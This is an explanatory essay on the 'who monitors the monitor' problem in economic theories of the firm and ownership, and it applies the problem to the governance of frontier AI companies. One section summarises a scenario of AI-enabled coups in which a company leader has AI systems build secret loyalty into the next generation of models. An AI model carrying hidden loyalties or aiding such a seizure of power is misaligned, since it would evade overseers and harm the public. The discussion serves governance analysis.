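# Who monitors the monitor: residual claims, ownership and frontier AI companies

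## The problem of overseeing the overseer

The regress of oversight is the problem that every overseer seems to need another overseer. It arises wherever people give a task to someone they cannot watch all the time, in police forces and courts as well as firms. In a workshop, for example, workers may slacken, so the firm hires a foreman to watch them. The foreman may doze, or take a cut of what the workers steal, so the firm hires an inspector to watch the foreman. But the inspector also works for a wage and has no better reason to do the job well, so the firm needs a second inspector to watch the first, and the same doubt arises about that person.

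In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed ending the regress of supervisors inside a firm by letting the person who supervises the team own its profit. Others have criticized the idea and proposed alternatives ever since. It has also become relevant to the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, where it matters a great deal who supervises the people in charge.

Even a short chain of overseers leaves someone unwatched. Suppose that one person can watch ten others. A thousand workers then need a hundred foremen, the foremen need ten inspectors, and the inspectors need one chief. Of these 111 overseers, only the chief has nobody above them, and hiring someone to watch the chief would leave that new person unwatched. Lax oversight at the top can also spread down the chain. Inspectors who know that the chief never reads their reports can stop writing honest ones,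 and the foremen will eventually notice that they can be lax too.

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked the idea of putting wives under guard when nobody could trust the guards. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for work on designing rules that self-interested people will follow, used Juvenal's question as the title of his prize lecture. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) sets the question beside a line from Plato's *Republic*, in which Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz did not fully agree with either. He remarked that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available", but many rules work tolerably well in practice, so something must be stopping the regress.

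Adding more layers of oversight will not solve this problem by itself. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. The two layers of oversight only increased the number of people who shared in the bribes.

### Two ways to stop the regress

One solution is a final authority whom people trust. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors". Their ethical standards rule out corruption, and they have enough power, money or public respect to keep the people beneath them honest. They need both qualities, because an honest judge whom everyone ignores can't prevent corruption. Hurwicz thought intervenors were rare but did exist, and observed that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. The weakness of this solution is that somebody has to recognise trustworthy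 people in advance, usually from how they behaved with much less power than the post will bring.

The other solution is an overseer whose own interest makes supervision unnecessary. Economists who study the firm usually call the overseer the monitor, meaning whoever measures, directs, rewards and dismisses the members of a team. If the monitor loses more by neglecting the job than by doing it, nobody has to check. Hurwicz made this idea precise by defining successful enforcement, in the strong sense, as a situation where every forbidden action a person could take leaves them worse off than some permitted one. He thought a somewhat weaker test more reasonable, because a normally law-abiding person may do badly by obeying the rules while everyone else cheats. The strong test doesn't depend on character, so a thoroughly selfish monitor can pass it.

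The bribery case ended this way. Unelected senior judicial officials ran a sting operation, and the corrupt staff went to court. The sting helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame for the corruption, so Hurwicz thought it reasonable to attribute their conduct to self-interest. He did not claim that self-interest always works out so well, and in his own example the staff who took the bribes were also acting in their own interest. The two groups acted differently because they stood to gain from different things, so anyone relying on self-interest has to look closely at what conduct the rewards encourage.

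Hurwicz also considered closing the chain of guards into a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Elections work a little like this, because voters can remove the officials who supervise the police, and the police protect the voters. A circle needs only a finite number of guards, but Hurwicz said it works only if watching actually produces honest behaviour. The three guards could also agree to split the treasure unless at least one of them is too honest or has something to lose by it, so the arrangement still depends on trust or self-interest.

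### The residual claim

The obvious reward for good supervision inside a firm is the profit. A residual claim is the right to what remains of a firm's earnings after it has paid everyone who is owed a fixed amount. The person or body that holds this right is the residual claimant.

Suppose a firm takes in 100 in a year and owes 90 in wages, rent, interest and supplies. The residual is 10. If the team works better and its output sells for 5 more, the fixed payments stay at 90 and the residual claimant gets 15. If the team slackens and its output sells for 5 less, the residual claimant gets 5. A 5 per cent change in revenue therefore changes the residual claimant's income by half. The workers, the landlord and the bank are paid the same in either case, so on this account only the residual claimant has a direct financial reason to care how well the team works.

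A residual claimant who can sell the business also takes a longer view. The Fraser Institute's *Firms Exist to Solve Problems*, a plain-language chapter on the school of economists to which Alchian and Demsetz belonged, points out that a hard-working team raises the price the business would fetch. The claimant therefore has a reason to build such a team now, even if most of the extra profit will arrive years later.

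Limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested and no more, caps the claimant's losses. If revenue falls to 85, the firm is 5 short of the 90 that it owes. A trader who runs a business in their own name has to find the missing 5 elsewhere, but the owners of a company normally do not. The creditors go short instead, so their payments are fixed only as long as the firm has enough money. The rule also applies to harm done to strangers. If the owners put in 20, and the firm causes damage of 1,000 and has nothing else to pay with, the owners lose their 20 and the remaining 980 falls on insurers, the state or the people whom the firm has hurt.

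Cash-flow rights are the share of a firm's profit and value that a holder receives. Control rights are the power to make decisions, above all to vote and to choose or remove directors. A shopkeeper who owns the shop outright has both, which is why everyday speech uses one word, "owner", for the two together. But a person can easily have one without the other. For example, someone with non-voting shares has cash-flow rights but no control, while a charity's trustee has control but no right to the surplus.

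In a large listed company, the managers make the daily decisions, often with a small share of the profit, while most of the residual claim belongs to shareholders who have little say. If the managers waste 5 million dollars and ten thousand people hold equal shares, each shareholder loses 500 dollars, which hardly justifies the effort of finding out. A firm can therefore have thousands of residual claimants and still lack an effective monitor. The Fraser Institute chapter also concludes that nobody has a strong incentive to watch the managers when nobody owns a large part of the company.

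A supervisor can also have neither right. One of the chapter's authors, a professor, used to set research papers for small groups of students and gave every member of a group the same grade. Most groups appointed a leader, whose duties included watching for slackers. The leader earned nothing extra for the work and could not throw anyone out. Any discipline came largely from gossip, since students told each other who had slacked and tended not to invite those people onto later projects. That can work in a class whose members study together for two years, but it would be a weak safeguard among strangers.

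### Three ways a monitor can fail

The most familiar failure is shirking, which means working less than one would if one bore the full loss that results. Suppose an easy year is worth 3 to the monitor and costs the firm 5. A monitor on a fixed salary gains 3 from an easy year and loses nothing. If the monitor holds the whole residual claim, the firm's loss of 5 falls on the monitor and outweighs the gain, so working is the better choice.

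Self-dealing is using control of a firm to divert its value to oneself. For example, a monitor might sell the firm a building for 5 more than it is worth. A monitor who holds the entire residual claim gains nothing from this, because the extra 5 comes out of their own claim. A monitor who controls the firm but holds only a tenth of the claim gains 5 and loses 0.5. The Fraser Institute chapter classifies expensive restaurant meals and first-class travel at the company's expense as shirking, and economists often do the same. Shirking and self-dealing deserve separate names because their remedies may differ. A lazy manager needs a reason to work, but a self-dealing manager may already be working hard and needs someone else to control access to the firm's money.

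Overreach is using control of a firm to harm people outside it or to take power over them. A factory might raise its residual from 10 to 15 by dumping its waste in a river, while the fishermen downstream lose 50. The firm's accounts leave out that loss unless a court or regulator makes the firm pay for it. Power is even harder to include in the calculation, since someone may want it for its own sake and be willing to give up profit to get it.

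The main question is which of these failures a residual claim prevents. Calculations of this kind suggest that the claim is a strong safeguard against shirking, a strong one against self-dealing only when one person holds nearly all of it, and a weak one against overreach. But they assume that the monitor cares mainly about money, can tell good work from bad, and couldn't get a better deal by letting the team fail. People have disputed all three assumptions.

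### Why the question arises at AI companies

In most industries, a public authority oversees firms and deals with harm to outsiders, and few people worry about the authority itself. Frontier AI companies, the handful that build the most capable systems, are a harder case because people may fear the companies' own leaders and could also fear any authority placed above them.

OpenAI's founders faced this problem in 2017, when they were negotiating over a new for-profit company. According to the account that OpenAI (2024) published during a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of those founders, Musk demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. The others refused because they thought one person's unilateral control would be contrary to the mission. This is one side's account of the dispute, but an email from the time supports the claim that they objected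 to Musk having so much control. Musk had been worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could use advanced AI to create a dictatorship. In the *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever tell Musk that they share the worry, and that it is therefore a bad idea "to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, and that this check would disappear if AI systems loyal to one person replaced them. A chief executive might also have a company's AI systems build secret loyalty into the next generation, which an outside body with weaker technology could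 find very hard to detect. These scenarios are hypothetical and involve systems well beyond those of April 2025. They bear on the regress because Forethought wants governments to oversee the companies more closely, but also wants safeguards against a coup by the people who run governments.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reached a similar view in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks four threats in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres and, last, AI companies themselves. Amodei has an obvious interest in ranking companies last, though it would have been easier to leave them off. He adds that ordinary corporate governance exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, and is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. He is worried about overreach, whereas ordinary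 governance deals with shirking and self-dealing.

A supervisor with real powers over the companies would help, but someone would still have to monitor the supervisor. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a supervisor inside each laboratory who could halt a training run or a release. They acknowledge that the supervisor would depend on the laboratory for access and for much of the expertise needed to judge its work, and that outsiders would struggle to judge the supervisor. A supervisor may also fail to use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that there is "no last checker, only the next one", and propose that the body that watches the supervisors publish its own funding, decisions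 and mistakes.

When people fully trust neither a company's leaders nor whoever might oversee them, a discipline that works from inside and needs no overseer is appealing. Ownership might provide it, and three arrangements test this idea. Founders may hold large stakes or shares with special voting rights, which can give them both profit and power, or power well beyond their share of the profit. A capped-profit arrangement limits investors' returns to a set multiple and sends the excess elsewhere, so investors gain nothing from further success once they reach the cap. A nonprofit may own or control the company, which leaves the final say with people who are not allowed to take the surplus for themselves.

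## The case for making the monitor the owner

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) begins with two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. Anyone can weigh the load, but the weight does not show how much of the work each man did. Alchian and Demsetz call this team production, meaning joint work whose output nobody can split into each member's contribution. They use it to argue that a team needs a boss, and then that the boss needs to be an owner.

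In their notation, a team makes an output Z from inputs X₁ and X₂, and Z is not the sum of one part that depends only on X₁ and another that depends only on X₂. The cross-derivative ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂ is not zero, so the value of a little more effort from one man depends on how hard the other is working. If Z = X₁X₂ and each man's effort runs from 0 to 10, two men at full effort load 100 units, and they load 50 if one of them drops to 5. When he goes back to full effort, he adds 50 units if his partner is working at 10, but only 25 if his partner is also at 5. If two people instead pick apples into their own baskets, anyone can weigh each basket and add the two figures.

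The formula matters less than the cost of finding out who did what. If the employer could measure each loader's effort at no cost, he could pay for effort, however entangled the output was. Conversely, when two people throw parcels onto an unwatched heap, their outputs are separable in principle, but nobody can tell afterwards who threw which parcel. Alchian and Demsetz accept that neither loader would have any reason to shirk if detection were free.

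### Why slackness pays in a team

Suppose ten people share a team's earnings equally. An hour's rest is worth 6 to the person who takes it and reduces the team's earnings by 10. Someone working alone would lose the whole 10, so they would keep working. In the team, the same person loses only 1 and gains 6, so they are better off resting. But if all ten rest, each gains 6 in leisure and loses 10 in pay, so all are worse off than if everyone had worked. The members therefore have a reason to want better detection of resting, even though it would catch them too.

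Some shirking survives in any team because detecting all of it would cost too much. Alchian and Demsetz give an example from their own profession. Professors use the university's telephones and paper for private purposes. Administrators could trace each culprit, but the search would cost more than it saved, so the professors keep these small privileges and receive somewhat lower salaries.

Competition from outsiders might keep team members working hard without a boss, but it has two weaknesses. An outsider could offer to replace a slack member for a smaller share of the earnings, and members would work harder for fear of being replaced. But the outsider has to know who is slacking, and the team's total output, which is what outsiders can see most easily, doesn't show this. The newcomer also faces the same temptation after joining. Someone who accepts 8 per cent of the earnings in place of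 a member who had 10 per cent bears 8 per cent of the loss from an hour's rest instead of 10, and so has slightly more reason to slacken than the person who left.

### Who will monitor the monitor?

The team can instead let one person specialise as its monitor. Alchian and Demsetz point out that a good observer can learn a lot that can't be learned from the cargo's weight, such as how quickly a man moves to the next crate, how many cigarette breaks he takes and whether the crate tilts towards his side.

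The monitor can slacken too, so Alchian and Demsetz ask "who will monitor the monitor?" Other people can compete for the monitor's post, but this has the same defects as competition for a place on the team. They therefore propose a further constraint: giving the monitor the residual claim, which is title to the team's net earnings after everyone else has received an agreed payment. Suppose that ten workers will each waste an hour a day, at a cost of 10 each, unless the monitor takes trouble that he or she would pay 40 to avoid. With an equal share in an eleven-way split, the monitor bears only about 9 of the 100 lost and lets it happen, but a monitor who holds the whole residual claim bears all 100 and so takes the trouble.

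The arrangement also replaces the workers' small shares of the output with fixed wages, so they would shirk more than before if nobody watched them. The firm gives up these ten weak incentives to give the monitor a strong one. This is worthwhile only if the monitor can judge people's work reasonably cheaply by observing it, which the paper makes a condition for the firm to exist.

The paper describes two constraints on the monitor, competition from other monitors and a residual claim that gives the monitor an "added incentive" not to shirk. People often omit the competition and summarise the argument as if profit alone disciplined the boss. The paper says only that combining specialisation with a residual claim will "reduce shirking", which leaves room for other safeguards. A monitor whom nobody can challenge for the post faces only one of the two constraints.

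### Five rights that make an owner

A motive to monitor is useless without the power to act on what one finds. Alchian and Demsetz therefore define the owner of a classical firm by five rights held together:

1. **The right to the residual.** This makes the monitor's own income depend on how well the team works.
2. **The right to observe how the members work.** This supplies the evidence that total output can't.
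3. **The right to be the common party to every member's contract.** The monitor can then change one person's pay or duties without reopening everybody else's terms.
4. **The right to alter the membership of the team.** Any member can leave, but only the monitor can remove somebody else while the team carries on.
5. **The right to sell all of these rights.** The monitor can collect the value of future improvements now, and someone who would do the job better can buy the position.

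The student group leaders in the Fraser Institute chapter had only the right to observe. A salaried chief executive is closer to an owner, since he or she can watch employees, renegotiate their contracts and dismiss them, but receives little of the residual. A small shareholder owns a piece of the residual that is easy to sell but has no practical way to supervise anybody.

Alchian and Demsetz deny that firms rest on authority, although the list makes the owner sound like a ruler. In their view, an employer who dismisses or sues a worker is no different from a customer who stops buying from a grocer or sues over bad food. The worker can likewise "fire" the employer by leaving. On this account, people accept a monitor because they earn more in a team that has one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition* repeats the economist Steven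 Cheung's example of men who towed riverboats in China before the communist regime and agreed to hire someone to whip them. If the story is accurate, it shows that workers may choose to be driven hard. It doesn't explain what kept the man with the whip from neglecting his job or favouring his friends, which is the part of the problem the residual claim is supposed to solve.

### When several people share the profit

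Alchian and Demsetz's argument depends on what they call an auxiliary assumption, that a team does better when the central monitor holds the whole residual. Sharing the profit gives the other members a reason to work harder but weakens the monitor's incentive, and they assume that the second effect is larger in most teams. As indirect evidence, they note that Western firms were free to share profits with all their workers and seldom did, so presumably it did not pay. That is suggestive, but workers might also refuse profit shares because they can't afford a fall in income in a bad year.

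They do expect profit sharing in small teams, where each person's share is large, and in work that is hard to supervise. A foreman can direct dock workers in detail without loading cargo himself, but a manager who directed a lawyer that closely would have to prepare much of the case. Lawyers therefore often form partnerships and share the profit, which gives each partner a reason to keep the others honest.

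Yugoslavia was the hard case for the theory, because the state had made profit-sharing general there, including in large firms with ordinary industrial workers. The theory implies that a manager who holds only a small part of the residual must be restrained in some other way. Alchian and Demsetz pointed to the employee committees of the larger firms, which could recommend that the state end a manager's contract. They conjectured that the committees had this power because shared profits gave managers too much reason to shirk. Yugoslavia's official belief in workers' self-management could explain the committees just as well. Still, the case shows how limited the original solution is, because once the residual claim is divided, someone has to monitor the monitor again.

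Large Western corporations divide the residual claim too. They need more capital than one person can usually provide, so they sell shares to thousands of people. Most of those people would shirk the work of studying the company's decisions, so shareholders delegate the decisions to managers and keep the power to replace them. Shareholders can also sell their shares without anyone's permission, which lets unhappy investors leave and ambitious ones buy in.

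Suppose a company's shares trade at 80 dollars and would be worth 100 under better managers. An investor who buys ten million shares at an average of 85 dollars would gain 150 million dollars if the shares reached 100, enough to pay for an expensive fight to replace the managers that no small shareholder would start. The gain comes quickly because the share price rises as soon as buyers expect years of improvement. Alchian and Demsetz describe such contests as a temporary return to the classical firm, in which people who hold a large part of the residual have power. The shares may be spread among many owners again after the contest.

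Takeovers are a costly way to supervise managers. Demsetz (1983), in *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*, conceded that concentrating the shares after a poor performance is "at best a partial remedy", since the damage is already done. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, had gone further, arguing that shareholders are the wrong people to rely on for supervision. Sensible investors spread their money over many companies so that no single failure hurts them much, which also gives them little reason to watch any one company closely.

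Fama thought that managers were disciplined mainly by concern for their careers. A manager's record affects what other firms will pay, so even a manager on a fixed salary has something to lose. Managers also watch each other, because juniors can advance by overtaking a lazy or incompetent superior and everyone's prospects suffer when the firm does badly. At the top, outside directors act as referees among the senior managers, and the directors' own reputations depend on doing this well. Fama regarded takeovers as the "discipline of last resort".

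If Fama is right, a firm can have good managers without anyone who looks much like an owner. But the job market disciplines only managers who care about their next job, so it probably does little to restrain a founder who controls the company and plans to stay until retirement.

### What happens as the owner sells

A founder who needs capital usually ends up somewhere between the classical owner and the salaried manager. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) analyse this middle case, using α for the fraction of the shares that an owner-manager keeps. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on a grander office bears the full cost, but a manager with 95 per cent of the shares (α = 0.95) bears only 95 cents of it, and so will approve some spending that a sole owner would reject.

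A simple example shows how the effect grows. Suppose perquisites costing the firm F are worth 20√F to the manager, who bears αF of the cost. The manager chooses F to maximize 20√F − αF. The slope, 10/√F − α, is zero when √F = 10/α, so the manager chooses F = 100/α². The net gain is what the perquisites are worth to the manager minus their full cost, whoever bears it.

| Manager's share α | Cost of perquisites F | Worth to the manager | Net gain |
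|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 111 | 211 | just under 100 |
| 0.8 | 156 | 250 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1,600 | 800 | −800 |

Even a sole owner takes some perquisites, and is right to, because the owner pays for them in full and values them at more than they cost. Selling the first few per cent of the shares does almost no harm. At α = 0.5, spending on perquisites has quadrupled and they are worth only what they cost. Below that, they are worth less. The square root is only an illustration, and other tastes would give other numbers, but for any manager who enjoys perquisites, spending rises and the net gain falls as the manager bears less of the cost.

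Surprisingly, the seller bears the loss from extra perquisites if the buyer anticipates them. Suppose a firm would be worth 1,000 without any perquisites. Its sole owner takes perquisites that cost the firm 100 but are worth 200 to the owner, who then has a firm worth 900 and a total of 1,100. The owner then sells half the shares. A naive buyer would pay 450 for them, and the owner would then increase the perquisites to 400, reducing the firm's value to 600. A buyer who expects this pays only 300. The owner ends up with 300 in cash, shares worth 300 and perquisites worth 400, for a total of 1,000, which is 100 less than before the sale. The buyer loses nothing because the shares are worth the 300 paid for them.

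Jensen and Meckling prove the general result under the assumption that buyers correctly predict how the manager will behave. Under that assumption, the seller has a reason to accept supervision. If an audit costing 30 could hold the perquisites at 100, the seller would end up with 1,070 instead of 1,000, and would gladly write the audit into the terms of sale. The proof does not cover buyers who misjudge the manager and lose money.

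All these losses are usually called agency costs. Jensen and Meckling define them as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the remaining harm from decisions that still differ from those best for the principal. Perquisites are the easiest part to graph, but Jensen and Meckling thought the main damage more likely came from lost effort, since a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to work at finding new ventures or learning about new technologies.

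Their basic model also assumes that the outside shares carry no votes, so nobody can dismiss the manager, and the manager's incentives depend mostly on α. They acknowledge that if the shares carried votes, a manager who sold too many would have to worry about losing the job.

Demsetz gives an idea of how small α is in practice. In the ten largest American manufacturers, directors and managers together owned an average of 2.1 per cent of the shares between 1973 and 1982. In ten manufacturers too small for the Fortune 500 list, they owned 32.5 per cent. But the smaller percentage was worth more, about 152 million dollars per company against 66 million. If the managers of an average company in the top ten spent a million dollars on a private jet, their shares would lose about 21,000 dollars in value. If they made a merger that cost the company a tenth of its value, their shares would lose about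 15 million. A small fraction of a huge company can therefore discourage large mistakes, but it does very little to discourage small indulgences.

The danger also depends on what the firm does. Alchian and Woodward (1988), in *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm*, call resources "plastic" when the person in charge can legitimately use them in many ways. A steel plant can do little except make steel, so its absentee owners have little to fear. A drug laboratory can pursue a modest, fairly certain project or a risky, ambitious one, and an outsider will struggle to tell which choice served the owners. Plasticity is harmful only when monitoring is also expensive. Cash, for example, can buy almost anything, but accountants can trace it. Alchian and Woodward named research and software among the most plastic activities, and frontier AI companies do a great deal of both. If they are right, who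 holds the residual claim matters more in those companies than in a steelworks, and monitoring is harder for whoever holds it.

### What the argument needs

The monitor has to bear losses as well as gains. Suppose an owner-manager has put 10 into a firm and borrowed 90, ignoring interest. A safe plan returns 110 for certain and leaves the owner with 20. A gamble returns 300 one time in four and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 75 on average. The owner keeps 210 if it succeeds and, under limited liability, owes nothing more if it fails, for an average of 52.5. The owner prefers the gamble, although it is worth 35 less than the safe plan, because the lenders bear most of the loss. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money. They add that lenders can't fully prevent it by contract, because a contract that covered every risky decision would amount to the lenders running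 the firm themselves.

Making the monitor the owner also works only if the monitor wants the money. Demsetz points out that a sole owner is free to spend profit on anything he or she enjoys, including power. Henry Ford became stubborn in his later years and, as Demsetz puts it, "consumed" dominance over the people around him while the company declined. Ford bore the lost profit himself, as the theory says an owner should, and evidently thought the dominance was worth it. His lieutenants could do nothing because he owned the company. Demsetz thought that shareholders in a public corporation would probably have stopped him sooner.

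Demsetz suggests that separating ownership from management can reduce indulgence. An owner who runs the firm may hire people of his own religion and accept lower profits because he enjoys working with them. If he retires and hires a manager with the same tastes, he still loses the profit but no longer gets the enjoyment. He will therefore demand a larger cut in the manager's pay or find a manager who hires on merit. This works only if the retired owner can see what the manager is doing.

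Ford's case also shows why somebody must be able to displace the monitor or buy the position. In principle, someone who could run a badly managed firm better can offer its owner more than it earns under the owner's management. Jensen and Meckling note that a capable manager rich enough to buy the whole firm would eliminate the agency costs of outside ownership. But few people can afford to buy a very large company, and an owner who values control above money can refuse any offer. Without a credible buyer or challenger, the only penalty for bad management is the owner's lost profit, which an owner like Ford will accept.

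The people the monitor directs must be able to leave. The comparison with the grocer is persuasive when another shop is nearby and another employer will pay about as much. It is weaker for a worker whose skills are valuable to only one firm. Alchian and Woodward call this danger holdup and illustrate it with Alfred Marshall's example of a steel mill built next to a power company. Once the mill's owners have sunk their money into the site, the power company can raise its prices and the mill will keep running, even though its owners never recover their investment. An employer can do something similar to a worker who has nowhere else to go. The residual then rises because the owner pays people less than promised, even though the team produces nothing extra.

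Finally, the argument holds only if the costs of the monitor's decisions fall on people who have dealings with the firm. If dock work becomes more dangerous, the dockers can ask for higher wages or quit, and the owner's profit falls either way. Someone who lives beside the dock and might die in an explosion there can do neither, like the fishermen downstream of the polluting factory.

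## The objection that the owner can profit from the team's failure

In Alchian and Demsetz's theory, the monitor receives the profit so as to have a reason to watch the workers. Ten years later, Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that a team can need an owner even if the owner never watches anybody. Economists use "moral hazard" for the temptation to behave badly when other people bear some of the consequences. Holmstrom's arrangement removes this temptation for the workers, but critics soon pointed out that it gives the owner a reason to behave badly.

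To follow the dispute, suppose two workers choose efforts e₁ and e₂ and produce e₁ + e₂ units, which sell for 1 each. Effort e brings a worker fatigue and lost leisure equivalent to a loss of e²/2. Everyone can see the total output, but nobody can see another person's effort. The example shows only the free-rider problem, in which each worker's income comes partly from the other's work. It is not team production in the strict 1972 sense, in which one person's effort changes the value of the other's, because output is a plain sum.

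The marginal cost of effort is e and the marginal product is 1, so the efficient effort is 1 for each worker. Output is then 2, each worker's effort costs 0.5, and the surplus is 1. If the workers share the output equally, each keeps only half of anything extra they produce and stops at an effort of 0.5. Output falls to 1, each worker's effort costs 0.125, and the surplus is 0.75. Unequal shares reduce the surplus further. With an 80–20 split, the efforts are 0.8 and 0.2 and the surplus is 0.66.

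Sharing among thousands weakens the incentive much further. *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchy"; 鵜野, 2024), a Japanese review of the debate, discusses a 1988 bonus plan in the fibres division of the chemical company Du Pont. If a marketing specialist there saved 10,000 dollars and half went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, she would receive 25 cents. But the specialist told a newspaper that she was checking expenses more often because of the plan, so people may respond to a shared bonus more than this arithmetic suggests.

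### Why no way of sharing everything works

Holmstrom proved that no way of dividing the output between the two workers would bring both up to an effort of 1. A sharing rule sets each worker's pay, sᵢ(x), for every possible output x, and it balances the budget if the payments always add up to x. The rule may fine some workers to pay others. The theorem applies to teams of two or more in which output rises smoothly with each person's effort and the efficient plan needs effort from everyone. In such teams, no budget-balancing rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own effort alone.

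The proof is short if pay also varies smoothly with output. Each worker adds effort until the extra pay equals the extra cost, while efficiency requires the extra output to equal the extra cost. Both conditions hold only if each worker's pay rises by 1 when output rises by 1. This is impossible with two or more workers, because the payments add up to the output and so their total pay rises by only 1.

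In *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in Holmstrom's argument, Border calls this a "fake proof" because a rule might have sudden jumps. The full proof deals with jumps by looking at a small shortfall in output, such as 1.9 instead of 2. A worker who caused this by cutting effort from 1 to 0.9 gained 0.095 from working less, so the rule must cut that worker's pay by at least 0.095. Output doesn't show which worker it was, so the rule must take at least 0.095 from both, or 0.19 in all. But output fell by only 0.1, and a rule that pays out all output can't cut total pay by more than that.

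Border's version of the theorem assumes that workers care only about their average pay, so it does not cover workers who dislike risk. Rasmusen (1987) showed that a team of such workers can sometimes reach the efficient output with a balanced budget. For example, the team could agree that after a shortfall it will draw lots and one member will pay a large sum to the others. The money stays within the team, and dread of the draw gives everyone a reason to avoid a shortfall. This works only if the members have a large sum to lose.

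### An owner who need not watch

The other solution is to make the team forfeit more than the output it failed to produce. Suppose each worker gets 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one worker puts in effort of 1, the other can do the same and end up with 0.5 after the cost of effort, but would lose the whole wage by doing even slightly less. Neither worker gains by doing less, so the surplus is back to 1.

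Someone outside the team has to take the forfeited output. The workers could promise each other to destroy it, but if they produced 1.9 units, they would rather share them than throw them away. Both would know this beforehand, so the threat would deter neither. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, makes the same point about a team that produces 99 when the efficient output is 100. An outsider who keeps the 99 has no wish to waive the penalty. Economists call this outsider a budget breaker because the workers' pay no longer has to add up to what they produced.

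Holmstrom's owner is therefore much more passive than Alchian and Demsetz's, who needed five rights to supervise the team. As budget breaker, the owner only has to know whether the team reached its target. Holmstrom concluded that firms which partly separate ownership from labour will have an advantage over partnerships, which divide everything among the people who do the work. Group punishment wasn't new. 鵜野 repeats a recollection by the political scientist Thomas Hammond that the air force used it in basic training to make whoever had damaged the barracks confess.

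The target contract is fragile, though. A worker who expects the other to do nothing would have to produce 2 alone, at a cost of 2, to earn a wage of 1, so both may sit idle. Both workers also lose their wages if a machine breaks down and output is 1.9 despite full effort. Rasmusen notes that such random variation brings free riding back, because working a little less makes failure only somewhat more likely rather than certain.

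*The Firm As A Subeconomy* (Holmstrom 1999) describes a gentler contract. Each worker loses the full amount of any shortfall, so at an output of 1.9 each gets 0.9 and an owner can take the remaining 0.1. A worker then loses 1 for every unit of effort withheld, which is the right incentive, and would choose an effort of 1 even if the other did nothing. But if output fell below 1, the workers would owe money they might not have.

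### Paying a worker to fail

Under the target contract, the owner receives nothing when the team succeeds, because the two wages use up the whole output of 2. If one worker idles while the other works, output is 1, nobody has earned a wage, and the owner keeps the 1. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that such an owner has a reason to make the team fail.

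Suppose the two workers are Ann and Ben. Ann nets 0.5 by working, so she will idle if the owner secretly pays her more than that. The owner gains as long as the payment is below 1. Any payment between 0.5 and 1 therefore makes Ann and the owner better off at the expense of Ben, who has worked for nothing. The owner can gain even more by asking Ann to stop just short of the target, since this destroys hardly any output.

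| What happens | Output | Ann | Ben | Owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing, no owner | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | – | 0.75 |
| Both reach the target | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann idles for 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ann works at 0.99 for 1.25 | 1.99 | 0.76 | −0.5 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the team has produced almost everything it could, and the owner and Ann have divided Ben's wage between them. The owner is self-dealing, but there is hardly any shirking.

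The temptation remains even if the owner keeps something when the team succeeds. If the wages were 0.6 each, the owner would keep 0.8 from a successful team. But Ann would stop at 0.99 for any payment above 0.59, and the owner could then keep up to 1.40. The gentler contract has the same defect, since the owner's income rises by 1 for every unit the team fails to produce. And if Ben suspects a deal, he has no reason to work either, so the contract can fail even if the owner never offers a bribe.

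Eswaran and Kotwal used this objection to explain why firms spend so much on supervisors when a target contract would apparently save the expense. Owners probably seldom bribe workers to idle, but they can make a team miss its target in other ways. Du Pont's plan paid no bonus if the division earned less than 80 per cent of its profit target. According to 鵜野, employees feared that managers would write down the value of assets to wipe out the year's profit, and a union representative who supported the plan still asked how workers could tell whether they had reached the target.

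The objection is weaker against the monitor Alchian and Demsetz described. Suppose the owner watches both workers and pays each 0.6 for an effort of 1, leaving a residual of 0.8. If Ann idles and gets no wage, output falls from 2 to 1 and the residual falls to 0.4, so this owner loses and would never pay her to idle. 鵜野 also concludes that the 1972 proposal avoids these difficulties, probably because firms rarely give up direct supervision, even when they pay group bonuses.

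A monitor who owns the residual has a good reason to find out who is slacking, but also a reason to accuse people who aren't. Suppose both workers do their full share and the owner falsely says that Ben slacked. The owner saves Ben's wage of 0.6, which raises the residual to 1.4.

Miller and Hammond (1994) concluded in *Why Politics is More Fundamental Than Economics* that incentive schemes that solve problems of hidden effort or hidden information leave a residual. The right to this residual "creates a stake in inefficiency", because its holder can enlarge it by distorting the scheme. The owner's promise to leave the scheme alone is therefore generally not credible, yet the workers have to trust it. Miller and Hammond call this a political problem because it requires getting the people in charge to bind themselves to rules that are against their own interest.

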